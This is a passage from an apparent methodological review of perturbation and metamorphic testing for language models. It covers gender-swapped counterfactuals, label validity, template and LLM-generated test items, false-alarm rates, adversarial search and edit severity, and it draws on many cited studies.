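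A real classifier processes more than gender words, and the rest of a text may fit only one gender. *Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) swapped the gendered words in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*, producing the sentence "The next April David had his little boy". An ideal classifier would recognise that sentence as perturbed. Such sentences could lower a model's score even in a balanced collection, but the drop would then reflect how the model handles descriptions of men giving birth.

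Zhang and colleagues wrote the condition *g*(*g*(*x*)) ≠ *x* to exclude the swap, but it does not reliably do so either. Draelos changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but leaves "mayor" alone, because a modern reader would find "mayoress" stranger than a female mayor. A second swap doesn't bring back "mayoress", so the condition admits a text about a mayoress, but it excludes a text about a queen because the second swap restores the original.

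### When the right answer changes

An accuracy test also needs the correct label for every swapped text, and the old label may no longer apply. In "Anna told Peter that she had won", the winner is Anna. If a program changes only the pronoun, the winner is Peter. "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" is true, but the version with "man" is false, so a fact-checking system should change its answer. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, acknowledge that swapping words from a dictionary guarantees neither grammatical nor factual correctness.

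Sometimes the two versions are grammatical and make no factual claim, yet deserve different labels because society treats the two groups differently. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019) call these asymmetric counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. In their example, from toxic comment detection, a harmless comment that mentions "black power" is more likely to be toxic if the phrase is changed to "white power", so a good classifier should not always treat the two versions alike. Gender word lists contain similar pairs. The list that Gupta and colleagues used matches "feminism" with "masculism", but a comment praising one is not equivalent to a comment praising the other.

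Leaving toxic comments out of the test removes many asymmetric cases, but not those like the "black power" example, where the original comment is harmless. Garg and colleagues expect the problem to be harder in sentiment classification, where asymmetric cases may not fall so clearly under one label.

In medicine, a patient's sex can change the right advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of clinical triage, in which a physician or a model decides whether a patient can manage at home, should see a clinician, or needs a test or referral. Before swapping patients' gender, the researchers excluded cases that depend on sex, using a list of terms for pregnancy, anatomy, hormones, sex-specific diseases and reproductive procedures. Only 59 of the benchmark's 100 cancer cases have a swapped version, compared with 166 of 195 posts from r/AskDocs,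 a Reddit forum for medical questions.

The list is too broad because it includes "ultrasound", "thyroid" and "period", which also occur in cases where sex is irrelevant. It is also too narrow, since it includes "breast" but not "ductal carcinoma", the most common type of breast cancer, so a summary that names only the carcinoma would pass. No list of words can catch a test result whose meaning depends on sex, such as a haemoglobin level that is normal for a woman but low for a man.

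Physicians' decisions provide a better check. Three physicians judged whether the patient in each original case should see a clinician, and their majority decision served as the correct answer. Individual physicians agreed with that answer 94.0% of the time for the original cases and 91.7% for the swapped ones. By the earlier formula for invalid items, this 2.3-point drop would arise if the swap had reversed the right answer in about 2.6% of cases. The true share may be lower, because each physician's vote helped decide the majority on the original cases but not on the swapped ones. The filter therefore seems to have worked reasonably well, at least for this broad yes-or-no decision.

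### Mistakes in the swap itself

A swap can also insert the wrong pronoun, because some pronouns have two counterparts. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I like her" but to "his" in "Her coat is blue", and "his" can become either "her" or "hers". Draelos has a language model choose between the two permitted pronouns, and a program then checks that the reply is one of them. The method still turned "Daisy put her arm through his abruptly" into "David put his arm through her abruptly". The check could not catch this, because "her" was a permitted choice.

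Other words need exceptions. A program that replaces "man" wherever it finds those letters turns "manor" into "womanor". Draelos swaps "Miss" and "Count" only when they are capitalized, which leaves "I miss you" unchanged but still alters a sentence that begins with the verb "Count". The final list has more than 930 replacements, and some are approximate, such as "manservant" for "chambermaid". It also exchanges "beautiful" and "handsome". That suits a novel, but a sentiment classifier might react to the change of adjective rather than the change of gender.

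Even this careful method needed corrections by hand. Draelos edited about 15 of the 7,104 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice*, or 0.2%, and 42 of the 3,407 in *The Great Gatsby*, or 1.2%. (The paper gives 1.0% for *Gatsby* because it divides by the number of gendered words instead of sentences.) The rates may differ because Draelos proofread all of *Gatsby* but describes reading only long excerpts of *Pride and Prejudice*. Some corrections were matters of interpretation, such as moving a spot of shaving lather from a cheek to an ankle.

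Names cause more trouble. Gupta and colleagues checked 500 swapped sentences from web pages and found 22 incorrect, or 4.4%, mostly because a pronoun no longer matched a name. In one, a male baseball pitcher named Onelki Garcia became "she". Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, created such mismatches deliberately by swapping the gender words in fairy tales but not the names, so Cinderella becomes "he". They wanted to break the association between names and genders, and they did not trust a model to guess the gender of names from many cultures. Draelos instead renamed the characters, more than 80 of them in *Gatsby*, after finding that a male Elizabeth made the story hard to follow.

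Language models can handle unfamiliar words but do not swap gendered words consistently. In July 2026, Draelos asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. It changed the pronouns of the narrator's dog but not the "Finnish woman" who cooked the narrator's breakfast. Draelos attributes the omission to gender bias, though one sentence cannot establish the cause. Chance and colleagues found similar problems in GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. It often failed to change "father" to "mother", treated "pink" and "blue" as gendered, and replaced "canty", an old word for cheerful, with "cheerful". It also changed the plot of some stories, for example by having a heroine avoid the war that the original hero fought in.

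Even a few of these omissions may weaken the test. If the language model making the swaps tends to skip those that would contradict a stereotype, the test loses the items most likely to expose a biased model.

### Two tests that reported average drops

Chance and colleagues used FairytaleQA, a set of 10,580 questions about 278 stories, and swapped gender words in the story, question and reference answer in three ways. They trained T5, a language model from 2019, on the original stories and then tested it. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the wording of its answers matched the reference answers.

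| Version of the test | All questions | Questions about characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 85.7 |
| Swapped with a dictionary | 64.4 | 83.9 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 63.5 | 79.8 |
| Swapped with a dictionary compiled by GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 82.1 |

The researchers interpret the lower scores as evidence of learned gender bias. However, the overall loss ranges from 0.9 to 2.6 points depending on how they made the swap, so editing errors could account for much of it. The dictionary compiled by GPT-3.5 contained some nonsense entries. For example, after a program split "didn't" into two pieces, GPT-3.5 gave "dida" as the opposite-gender form of "didn". Editing errors may also explain the large loss on questions about characters after rewriting, if GPT-3.5 changed a character one way in the story and another way in the answer.

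One of the researchers rated 50 samples from each of the two methods that used GPT-3.5. Rewriting scored 5.0 out of 5 for keeping the storyline consistent, but it had altered plots elsewhere in the dataset, so a sample of 50 is evidently too small to reveal every kind of damage.

In the clinical benchmark, Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4o swap the patient's pronouns, nouns and age labels (a Reddit user's "28F" became "28M") and leave everything else unchanged. In another version, GPT-4o removed gender, so that "a 66-year-old male" became "a 66-year-old patient". The table shows how accurately models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether the patient should see a clinician.

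| Who decided | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to gender than physicians are. That may be true of some models, but unequal treatment of men and women cannot easily explain the largest losses. If 80% of the patients were of one gender and the cases were otherwise alike, DeepSeek's accuracy on men and women would have to differ by 39 points to produce its 23-point drop. DeepSeek lost about as much when GPT-4o removed the patients' gender. Its accuracy was similarly low, at 61.8% and 59.0%, on two other sets of rewrites that made patients sound more emotional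 or less certain without changing their gender. Those sets cover only some of the cases, so the comparison is rough.

GPT-4o produced all of these versions, so part of the loss may come from the rewriting itself. A tester could measure that part by swapping each case twice, which would restore the patient's original gender. Any remaining loss would come from the rewriting.

Changed labels are a less likely explanation, because the models still lost points when Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all three decisions and all four kinds of rewrite, Qwen lost 13.0 and DeepSeek lost 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8, but this is weak evidence of their consistency, because the researchers had selected cases in which their majority decision did not change. The researchers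 also concede that an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent.

### Comparing the male and female versions

The swap works much better as a paired fairness test, in which the tester checks for each text whether

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

This is an invariance test, so it works even if no one can tell which version is the original. In the balanced collection of 100 texts, it finds all 40 flips that the average did not show.

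To find out which gender the model favours, the tester should group the answers by the gender in the text, not by whether the text is original or swapped. The model in the example is right on all 100 male versions and on 60 of the 100 female versions, a gap of 40 points. The gap is the same whatever share of the original texts was about men. If 20 of the 40 flips had favoured women instead, the results would suggest that the model was unstable rather than biased.

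The comparison does not require a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues give the example prompts "She works as a" and "He works as a", which a fair model should continue in similar ways.

In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) applied the idea to programs that score machine-written text by comparing it with reference texts. They took 340 image captions that mentioned only men, swapped the gender words, and scored both versions against reference captions with no gendered words, so the references gave no reason to prefer either version.

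| Scoring program | Average, male version | Average, female version | Male version scored higher | Female version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.339 | 0.325 | 90% | 10% |
| MoverScore | 0.554 | 0.553 | 67% | 33% |
| BERTScore | 0.898 | 0.898 | 59% | 41% |
| BLEU | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0% | 0% |

BLEU counts matching words, so swapping gendered words that never appear in the references doesn't change its score. The other three metrics use trained language models. BERTScore's averages for the male and female versions are identical to three decimal places, but it scored the male version higher in 59% of the 340 pairs, more than chance would usually produce.

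The design weakens the conclusion because every male caption was an original and every female caption was an edited copy. A preference for unedited text would therefore look the same as a preference for men. Including captions that originally described women would distinguish the two preferences. Gao and Wan did reduce the risk by correcting the swaps by hand.

They also assumed that swapping gender words would not change how people judged the captions. This would be false for someone who saw a caption about a woman under a photograph of a man, but the assumption is safer here because the scoring programs never use the photograph.

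In a paired test, the tester therefore still has to know how the correct answers to the two versions relate. The answers may be the same, or they may differ in a known way, as when Chance and colleagues swapped the reference answers along with the stories. Items that involve pregnancy, asymmetric counterfactuals or claims about particular people are still invalid, so the tester has to remove them or work out the new answers.

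The swap must also cover every mention of the person. Changing only the first word of "She sold her house" gives "He sold her house", which introduces a second person. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) criticises earlier methods for changing a single word in short texts, and proposes changing several identity words together in documents of any length. Lohia reports better results than single-word methods on several benchmarks. Garg and colleagues leave repeated references to a group, and identity words with more than one meaning, to future work.

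Finally, as in any test that compares single answers, the tester needs to ask about each version several times.

### How the surrounding words affect the verdict

A model may treat "he" and "she" alike in a test's sentences but differently in nearly identical ones. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021; a different group from the one that measured learnability) examined this with a small sentiment classifier. They measured how much swapping a gendered word, such as "actor" for "actress", changed the probability it assigned to a positive review.

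The researchers kept only sentences in which the swap changed that probability by less than half a percentage point, so the classifier looked fair on all of them. Of these 34 sentences, two contained "actor". The researchers then replaced up to three other words in each sentence with non-gendered words that were likely in that position according to a language model. This produced 141,780 variants of the two "actor" sentences. The variants did not have to keep the original meaning, because the researchers compared the male and female versions of each variant only with each other.

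The classifier slightly favoured "actor" on the two original sentences but favoured "actress" on average across the variants. It also favoured the female word in most of the other pairs, in line with the results on the full test set. Training the classifier on gender-swapped reviews as well as the originals reduced the preference and lowered its accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.5%.

The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the researchers chose the original sentences for having almost no effect. The 141,780 variants are also far from independent, since they all come from two sentences, and another two might have given a different average. *Double Perturbation* argues that the method adds no bias of its own, because only the difference between the two versions counts. But the language model selected replacement words to fit a sentence containing "actor", so some may have suited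 "actress" less well. The result shows that two sentences are too few to support a conclusion, but it doesn't establish which conclusion is correct.

The same group found a similar weakness in tests with synonyms. They used other researchers' methods to train classifiers to withstand synonym swaps, then searched for slightly altered sentences in which replacing one word with a synonym changed the prediction. For two of the four classifiers, the search succeeded for about 96% of the test sentences. Some of these changes in prediction may be justified, because human annotators gave the same sentiment before and after the synonym swap for only 71% of the altered sentences, compared with 85% of the originals. The search also looked for the worst case, so its success rate doesn't measure how often people would write such sentences.

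A good result on one task may not extend to another either. Gupta and colleagues trained a compressed version of GPT-2 on both original and gender-swapped text. For each profession, they counted the model's male-sounding and female-sounding texts and divided the smaller count by the larger, so 1 means equal numbers. The average ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.75. But they found that models with more balanced writing were no fairer when classifying people's biographies by occupation.

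## What automatic generation allows and what it rules out

A program can produce a hundred thousand altered texts, but nobody can correct that many by hand. Gao and Wan could do so for 340 gender-swapped captions, and Draelos could proofread a novel. When a program generates texts at this larger scale, nobody will read most of them, so the tester has to know from the editing rule alone whether and how an edit changes the correct answer.

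### Why programs write the tests

Detecting a drop of two or three points takes about a thousand texts, and a tester who compares several edits, tasks and models needs that many for each combination. Cho and colleagues began with 1,000 texts for each of four tasks. Their program, LLMorph, turned these into about 178,000 test cases, which they ran on three models.

Programs also produce each test quickly. The rule-based edits in perturber, Tran's library, take a median of 23.8 microseconds each, so a million of them take about 24 seconds. A person who spent 20 seconds on each text would need more than 5,500 hours. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that hand-written contrast sets may be of higher quality, but point out that they are costly to produce again for every new task.

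Labelling test data is another expense. *From Untestable to Testable* explains that companies building on a ready-made language model often have no labelled data for testing, because they needed none for training. A tester can check a metamorphic relation without labels and has to define it only once.

If nobody reads the altered texts, a label-preserving edit must satisfy

ℓ(*g(x)*) = ℓ(*x*) for every *x* in *D*,

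where *D* is the collection of texts that the tester intends to edit. If the edit changes the label, a program must be able to compute the new one. Many instructive edits meet neither condition. Replacing "worn" with "banned" reversed the label of the argument about school uniforms, but no simple rule can find the corresponding word in an arbitrary argument. The table compares the main ways of generating tests without a human editor.

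| Method | What it can express | How it damages labels | Exact repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word rules | Typos, spacing, letter case, synonyms from a dictionary | Alters a word on which the answer depends | Yes, with a fixed random seed |
| Templates | New sentences with interchangeable names or adjectives | Inserts a word that does not fit the pattern | Yes, with the same word lists and seed |
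| Rewriting by a language model | Paraphrases, changes of style, new sentence structure | Adds, drops or reinterprets content | Only if the tester stores the texts |

### Character and word rules

A rule such as "swap two letters" can alter any word, including the one that decides the answer. In one test by Cho and colleagues, a misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" They classed the resulting failure as a false alarm, because the edit had changed the question too much to require the same answer.

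Whether a rule for replacing words is safe depends on the task. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) describes synonym replacement as CheckList's way of testing a model's knowledge of related words. Changing "tallest building" to "highest building" doesn't change the answer to a question. Changing "great" to "superb" in a film review keeps the label "positive". But Cho and colleagues point out that it may justify a higher score if the task is to rate how positive the review is.

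Testers can protect the parts of a text that are most likely to matter. Romanou and colleagues' typo function does not alter equations or mathematical expressions. Tran's function for removing stop words keeps question words, negations and logical words. Neither precaution clearly covers the "to" in "the price rose to 30 dollars", which is an ordinary preposition outside any equation.

Perturbation functions also need to protect program code. Romanou and colleagues applied their edits to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and word-level edits reduced scores almost to zero. When an edit split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their programs and produced lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. The researchers count this as brittleness. But if the edit also split names inside code that the model had to continue, a faithful continuation would not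 run either. Editing only the surrounding English would show how much of the loss came from it.

Such precautions also narrow what the test measures. People mistype formulas and variable names as well as ordinary words, and a test that leaves the formulas and names unchanged cannot show how a model handles typos in them.

Dhole and colleagues tried to record which tasks each edit suits. They invited researchers to contribute edits as short Python programs in return for co-authorship, and collected 117. Contributors had to list the tasks and languages each edit was intended for and add descriptive keywords. One sample program replaces amounts of money. Its listed tasks include text classification, and its keywords include "high-precision" and "possible-meaning-alteration".

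These tags are useful warnings, but a task name is too broad to guarantee that an edit preserves the label. Changing $5 to $900 in a message does not affect the label if the classification task is to decide whether the message is about shopping, but it may if the task is to decide whether an expense needs a manager's approval. The collection also includes edits that replace adjectives with antonyms or remove negations, so a tester cannot assume that every edit in it preserves labels.

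NL-Augmenter also contains 23 filters, which are programs that return true or false for a text based on properties such as length or toxicity. Dhole and colleagues use them to compare a model's performance on different parts of a dataset, not to check edits. A tester could also use a filter to restrict *D*, for instance by swapping gender words only in texts without personal names. The labels are then more likely to remain correct after the edit, but the results apply only to texts that passed the filter.

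*TextFlint* (2021), which presents a toolkit for English and Chinese, reports human ratings of original and altered texts. For its task-specific edits, the average plausibility and grammaticality ratings of the two versions usually differed by less than 0.2 points. This shows that the edits produce natural text, but not that the labels are right, since even the question about smoking cancer and getting lung marijuana was grammatical.

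Edits can carry stronger guarantees of preserving meaning when a formal language defines that meaning. Several of perturber's edits rewrite JSON Schema, a language for specifying which fields a data file may contain. Reordering the fields listed in a schema does not change which files are valid. But the program that makes the edit may still contain mistakes. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that found that many publicly shared code edits meant to preserve a program's behaviour changed it.

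### Templates

A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills from lists of words. Ribeiro and colleagues use templates in CheckList to write minimum functionality tests. Each test is a small set of simple labelled examples that checks one ability.

*LoNLI* (2021) applies the method to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One template has the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are {ADJ}" and the conclusion "{NAME1} is {ADJ}". If John and Harry are apathetic, John is apathetic, so the correct label is always "follows". With 100 names and 50 adjectives, the template yields 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 examples. *Beyond Value* (2022), which adapts CheckList to software agents that learn by trial and error, credits the approach with quickly producing "thousands of valid and reproducible tests".

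The examples are valid only if every word suits the pattern. "John and Harry are similar" does not imply "John is similar", so including "similar" among the 50 adjectives would make 9,900 examples invalid. But templates make human checking practical even for very large tests, because the tester can find the problem by reading 50 adjectives instead of 495,000 examples.

Templates also make it easy to change the label on purpose. If the premise becomes "Either John or Harry is apathetic", the conclusion no longer follows, whichever names and adjective fill the slots. Replacing "and" with "or" in ordinary prose would not guarantee a change of label.

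The drawback is that all 495,000 examples have the same structure, so a model may get every one right or every one wrong depending on whether it has mastered that structure. A standard error calculated as if the examples were independent would be far too small. Template sentences also tend to be shorter and simpler than what people write, so they are better suited to testing a single ability than to estimating performance in everyday use.

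### Rewriting by a language model

Rules and templates cannot paraphrase an arbitrary paragraph or turn a formal request into a casual one. Cho and colleagues wrote ordinary functions for 15 of their 36 relations and used a language model, Hermes 2, for the rest. They prompted the model with an instruction such as "Paraphrase the following text" and a few examples.

They argue that a language model's output is usable in tests because it is consistently grammatical. That is an advantage over crude word replacement, but a fluent rewrite can still change the answer. Dhole and colleagues also object that Polyjuice, an automatic and scalable tool that alters examples with GPT-2, gives the tester little control over the kind of change it makes.

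Zheng and colleagues warn that language models may replace the bottleneck of automating tests with a "validity bottleneck". The results they survey vary with the system being tested. In an early study, ChatGPT proposed metamorphic relations for nine systems, and many were vague or wrong. A later system tested simulations, including those of data centres and autonomous vehicles, and over 99% of the altered inputs it produced were correct. These inputs have a fixed structure, which probably makes them easier to get right than paraphrases of ordinary prose.

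A faithful paraphrase can also make a question easier, and Romanou and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's paraphrases did so. Their results do not show a uniform benefit. The most harmful of three paraphrase styles lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, but lowered none of the other seven main models' scores by more than 1.2. A general tendency for models to do better on text from their own developer's models cannot explain this difference, since OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5. But GPT-4o's wording may still have helped the other models, whose scores might have fallen further with human paraphrases.

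Comparing the results with those for paraphrases written by people would help settle this. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace that found models consistently did worse when people reworded the instructions. That study used earlier models and didn't reword the questions, so it only suggests that human paraphrases are harder.

Rewriting is also difficult to repeat. Cho and colleagues could not fix Hermes 2's random choices, so running their program again could produce different tests. They considered this a minor problem because they saw no significant differences in preliminary runs and averaged over many texts. That argument applies to the averages, but a researcher who wants to examine a particular failure needs the exact text that caused it. Publishing the altered texts, as Cho and colleagues did, solves this problem.

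### Making an edit repeatable

Tran designed perturber because researchers often reimplement the same edits with small differences, so "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies. Brittlebench by default gives every word a 50% chance of a typo. Perturber has one edit that introduces character-level typos and another that imitates keyboard slips, common misspellings and missed spaces. A model's scores under these three edits may not be comparable.

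Perturber sorts its 68 edits into 11 families and gives each edit a fixed name, definition and list of settings. A call to the library specifies the text, the edit's name, its settings and a seed, which is a number that determines all the random choices, such as which letters to swap. Repeating a call therefore reproduces its output exactly. Tran confirmed this over 20 repetitions and five seeds for all 63 edits that do not use a language model, some of which are outside the public catalogue. Tran excludes another 16 edits, which do use a language model, from the guarantee.

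Applying one edit per call lets a tester attribute a loss to a particular edit. A tester who wants several edits chains the calls and has to choose their order, which can change the resulting text. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", but joining them first gives "Helloworld". Romanou and colleagues found that changing the order of two edits could change how much accuracy Qwen3-8B lost.

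A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but the result may still be unrepresentative because one seed produces only one set of typos, which may hit more important words than usual. A tester should therefore fix several seeds and report how much the score varies between them. A fixed seed also reproduces any incorrect edits. Tran checked whether edits preserved meaning, found two defects in the library, and corrected them.

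Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the model version, prompt and generation settings as well as the edit, since companies may change their commercial models without notice. The same typo can then lead to a different answer because the model has changed.

### Why false alarms gather among the failures

A perturbation rule that invalidates few items can still make a large share of the reported failures false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the items in an invariance test are invalid, and that a model changes its answer on 90% of these, usually correctly because the question has changed, and on 10% of the valid items. Out of 1,000 items, 45 of the 50 invalid ones and 95 of the 950 valid ones fail. Of these 140 failures, 45 (32%) are false alarms.

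In general, if a share *v* of the items is invalid, and the model fails a share *w* of the invalid items and *u* of the valid ones, the share of false alarms among the failures is

*vw* / (*vw* + (1 − *v*)*u*).

The table keeps *w* at 90%.

| Failure rate on valid items | False alarms if 5% of items are invalid | False alarms if 1% are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 4% |
| 10% | 32% | 8% |
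| 2% | 70% | 31% |

As models become more robust, invalid test items cause a larger share of their measured failures. A set of edits that worked well for the fragile models of 2020 may be too unreliable for testing a much stronger model. If 5% of the items are invalid, the measured failure rate cannot fall below 4.5%, even if the model handles every valid item correctly.

*From Untestable to Testable* recommends rerunning a set of metamorphic tests whenever the model or prompt changes and watching the failure rate. A sudden rise may reveal a real problem, but it may also mean that the model has become better at noticing altered questions and so fails more of the invalid items.

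About 60% of the LLMorph failures that Cho and colleagues inspected were real faults. If the same share held for all failures, which averaged 18% of tests, about 11% of all tests would have exposed real faults and 7% would have been false alarms. The estimate is rough because they inspected three failures for each combination of model, task and relation, however often that combination failed. In earlier studies of metamorphic testing for language software, the reported share of false alarms ranged from zero to 57%.

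Invalid edits were the most common cause, and the method of comparing answers caused many of the others. In question answering, the program sometimes treated "unknown" and another phrase with the same meaning as different answers. In a test about how Charles I and Charles II were related, "son" and "successor" were both acceptable, but the program allowed only one answer.

Because their datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model had answered the original text correctly. In about 27% of tests, it had answered incorrectly but still satisfied the relation. In about 11%, it had answered correctly but violated the relation after the edit. They count the second group as faults that ordinary labelled testing misses, which makes it the main argument for adding metamorphic tests. But some of that 11% must be false alarms, because a competent model produces the same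 pattern on an invalid item, where the edit has changed the question and therefore the correct answer.

Repeating the tests helps rule out chance failures, but it does not remove false alarms caused by invalid edits, so the tester still has to check the text. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing cases nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the failures they had inspected by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms due to invalid edits. This makes sense because the damaged question is the same in every run, while a real fault may appear in only some of a model's answers. If a tester has 60 real faults and 20 invalid items and keeps only those that fail all ten times, about 13 real faults and 9 invalid items remain, and the invalid share rises from 25% to 42%.

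Reading only the failures takes much less work than reading every item. In the example with 1,000 items, a person would read 140 texts and discard the 45 invalid ones. That leaves 95 failures among 955 items, or 9.9%, which is close to the true rate of 10%. A small error remains because nobody would read the five invalid items that the model passed.

### Searching for failures

An adversarial search keeps only the edits that change a model's answer, so all of its results are failures. With the numbers above, 32% of the edits it keeps would be invalid, although only 5% of the edits it tried were invalid.

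The search also gets several attempts at each text, which is especially misleading for a robust model. Imagine a model that never changes its answer on a valid edit but still does so on 90% of the invalid ones. A single random edit makes it fail on 4.5% of texts. If a search tries up to 50 edits per text, and each has an independent 5% chance of being invalid, it succeeds on

1 − 0.955⁵⁰ ≈ 90%

of texts. The attack would appear devastating, although every success was a false alarm. If stricter constraints reduced the share of invalid edits to 0.5%, the success rate would fall to about 20%. Real edits to the same text are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. They do show how the stricter constraints of Morris and colleagues could cut TextFooler's success rate so sharply without any change in the model.

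Non-adversarial edits avoid this selection, but reporting the loss from the most harmful edit can bring it back. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the most harmful of six word-level edits and 3.2 points on average across all six. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points under its most harmful edit and 5.5 on average. The most harmful edit for GPT-5 was typos, which sometimes change a question's meaning, while for Claude it was runs of extra spaces, which are unlikely to. Reporting the largest loss may therefore favour edits that spoil more items, but it does not always do so.

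Adversarial search is still the right way to find rare weaknesses. If one edit in 10,000 gets a forbidden message past a filter, a test with 1,000 random edits has a 90% chance of missing it, but a determined spammer can keep trying. Romanou and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2024), who go further and argue that a model's worst performance across rewordings of a question is more informative than its average, because it gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

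Random and searched edits can complement each other. Dhole and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal to divide a system's operating conditions into separate dimensions, then use random edits to estimate average performance along each one and searched edits to estimate the worst case. Searched edits need closer checking, so people should read the successful ones and discard any that are invalid.

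Texts found by such a search are a poor basis for comparing models. If the search selected them because they fooled model A, model A fails on all of them by construction, but they were not selected for fooling model B. A fair comparison requires a separate search against each model, with the same constraints and number of attempts.

### When one model writes, judges and answers

A language model can write an altered text, judge whether it is valid, and answer it. Using the same model for more than one of these jobs can hide its mistakes.

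Suppose a model wrongly treats "inflammable" as meaning "unable to burn" and paraphrases "The liquid is inflammable" as "The liquid does not burn". When asked whether the liquid is safe near a flame, it answers yes to both versions and passes the invariance test. A model that interprets the word correctly answers no to the original and yes to the paraphrase, so it fails. The test therefore favours the model that made the mistake. If that model also checks the paraphrase for accuracy, it will probably accept it.

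In the study by Cho and colleagues, Hermes 2 rewrote texts and was also one of the three models tested, a possible source of bias that they acknowledge. It had the highest failure rate, 21%, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 and 14% for GPT-4, but its rate might have been higher still on texts it had not rewritten. Repeating the tests with rewrites from a model that is not being tested would show how large the effect is.

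Using one model to write the perturbed texts and another to check them can remove many errors. Suppose 5% of the written texts are invalid and the checker accepts every valid one. If the checker misses 10% of the invalid texts, about 0.5% of the accepted texts are invalid. If the same model does both jobs and misses 80% of its errors because it misunderstands the same words both times, the figure is about 4%. Tran used a different, stronger model to check perturber's model-written edits. For Brittlebench, GPT-4o graded its own paraphrases alongside human raters.

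Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families to write the tests, answer them and judge the results, because models from the same family may share training data and have similar biases. Models from different companies may also have learned from some of the same web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

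## Severity, realism and what to count as a failure

Studies that add typos differ in how many they add and in how they make them. Moradi and Samwald allowed between one and four edits per text, and most of their published scores are for one edit. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues set the probability of a typo at 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character. In a 20-word question, a single edit misspells one word, while Brittlebench's function misspells about ten. The definition of a perturbation therefore includes its severity, which is how much of the text it changes. Zhang and colleagues write the function as *g*(*x*; β), where β is its settings.

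Unequal severities also make it hard to compare edits within one benchmark. Brittlebench splits words with a probability of 0.3, and all eight of its main models lost less accuracy to split words than to typos. Split words may be easier to understand than typos, or there may have been fewer of them.

### How damage grows with severity

More edits usually do more damage, but not in proportion. When Moradi and Samwald made one character-level edit per question, RoBERTa lost an average of 17.1 points at sorting questions by type. With up to four edits it lost 18.9, so the first edit accounted for most of the loss.

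Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos and padding characters (stray characters around the prompt) in tests of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell at a mostly steady rate as typos increased. Padding had irregular effects. Extra spaces and line breaks often made little difference, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper losses. A tester can therefore make a reasonable guess about accuracy at a typo rate between two tested rates, but a result for five quotation marks is little help in predicting the result for ten.

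Two edits together can reduce a model's performance much more than either alone. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by about 45 points.

The choice of starting texts also affects such curves. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos spread from 1 to 16 tokens. Each model started at 100% because the test used only questions it had answered correctly without typos. This meant that no wrong answers could become right and offset the losses. In the film-review example at the start, 80 answers became wrong and 20 became right, a loss of 6 points. Among the 900 reviews that the model originally classified correctly, the loss is 8.9 points.

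### Texts that the edit leaves unchanged

Many edits find nothing to change in some texts. Tran's catalogue has one function that converts American spellings to British ones and another that adds commas to large numbers. A question without such a word or number stays as it was. If an edit changes a share *c* of the texts and lowers accuracy on those texts by *d* points, accuracy on the whole set falls by

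*c* × *d*.

If an edit changes 20% of the texts (*c*) and lowers the score on those texts by 10 points (*d*), the tester reports a loss of only 2 points. An edit that changes every text and lowers the score by 4 points then looks twice as harmful, although it does less than half as much damage on the texts it changes.

A company that wants to know how much an error lowers accuracy in daily use needs the diluted loss, provided the test texts contain the error as often as real messages do. Someone comparing a model's robustness to two edits needs the loss on the changed texts alone, with *c* reported beside it.

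The clean score has to come from only the texts that the edit can change. Suppose these texts are harder than average, and a model gets 80% of them right before the edit and 70% after it, but scores 90% on the whole collection. The true loss is 10 points, but using the whole collection's score as the baseline would give 20.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, built test sets of up to 1,500 items per edit and kept only items that were still relevant after the edit. They tested large language models on 300 of these items both with and without the edit, so the selection of items can't explain a difference between those scores. RoBERTa scored 57.3% on items with character errors and 72.7% on the ordinary test set, but part of that 15-point gap may come from the selection of items.

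### Resemblance to what people write

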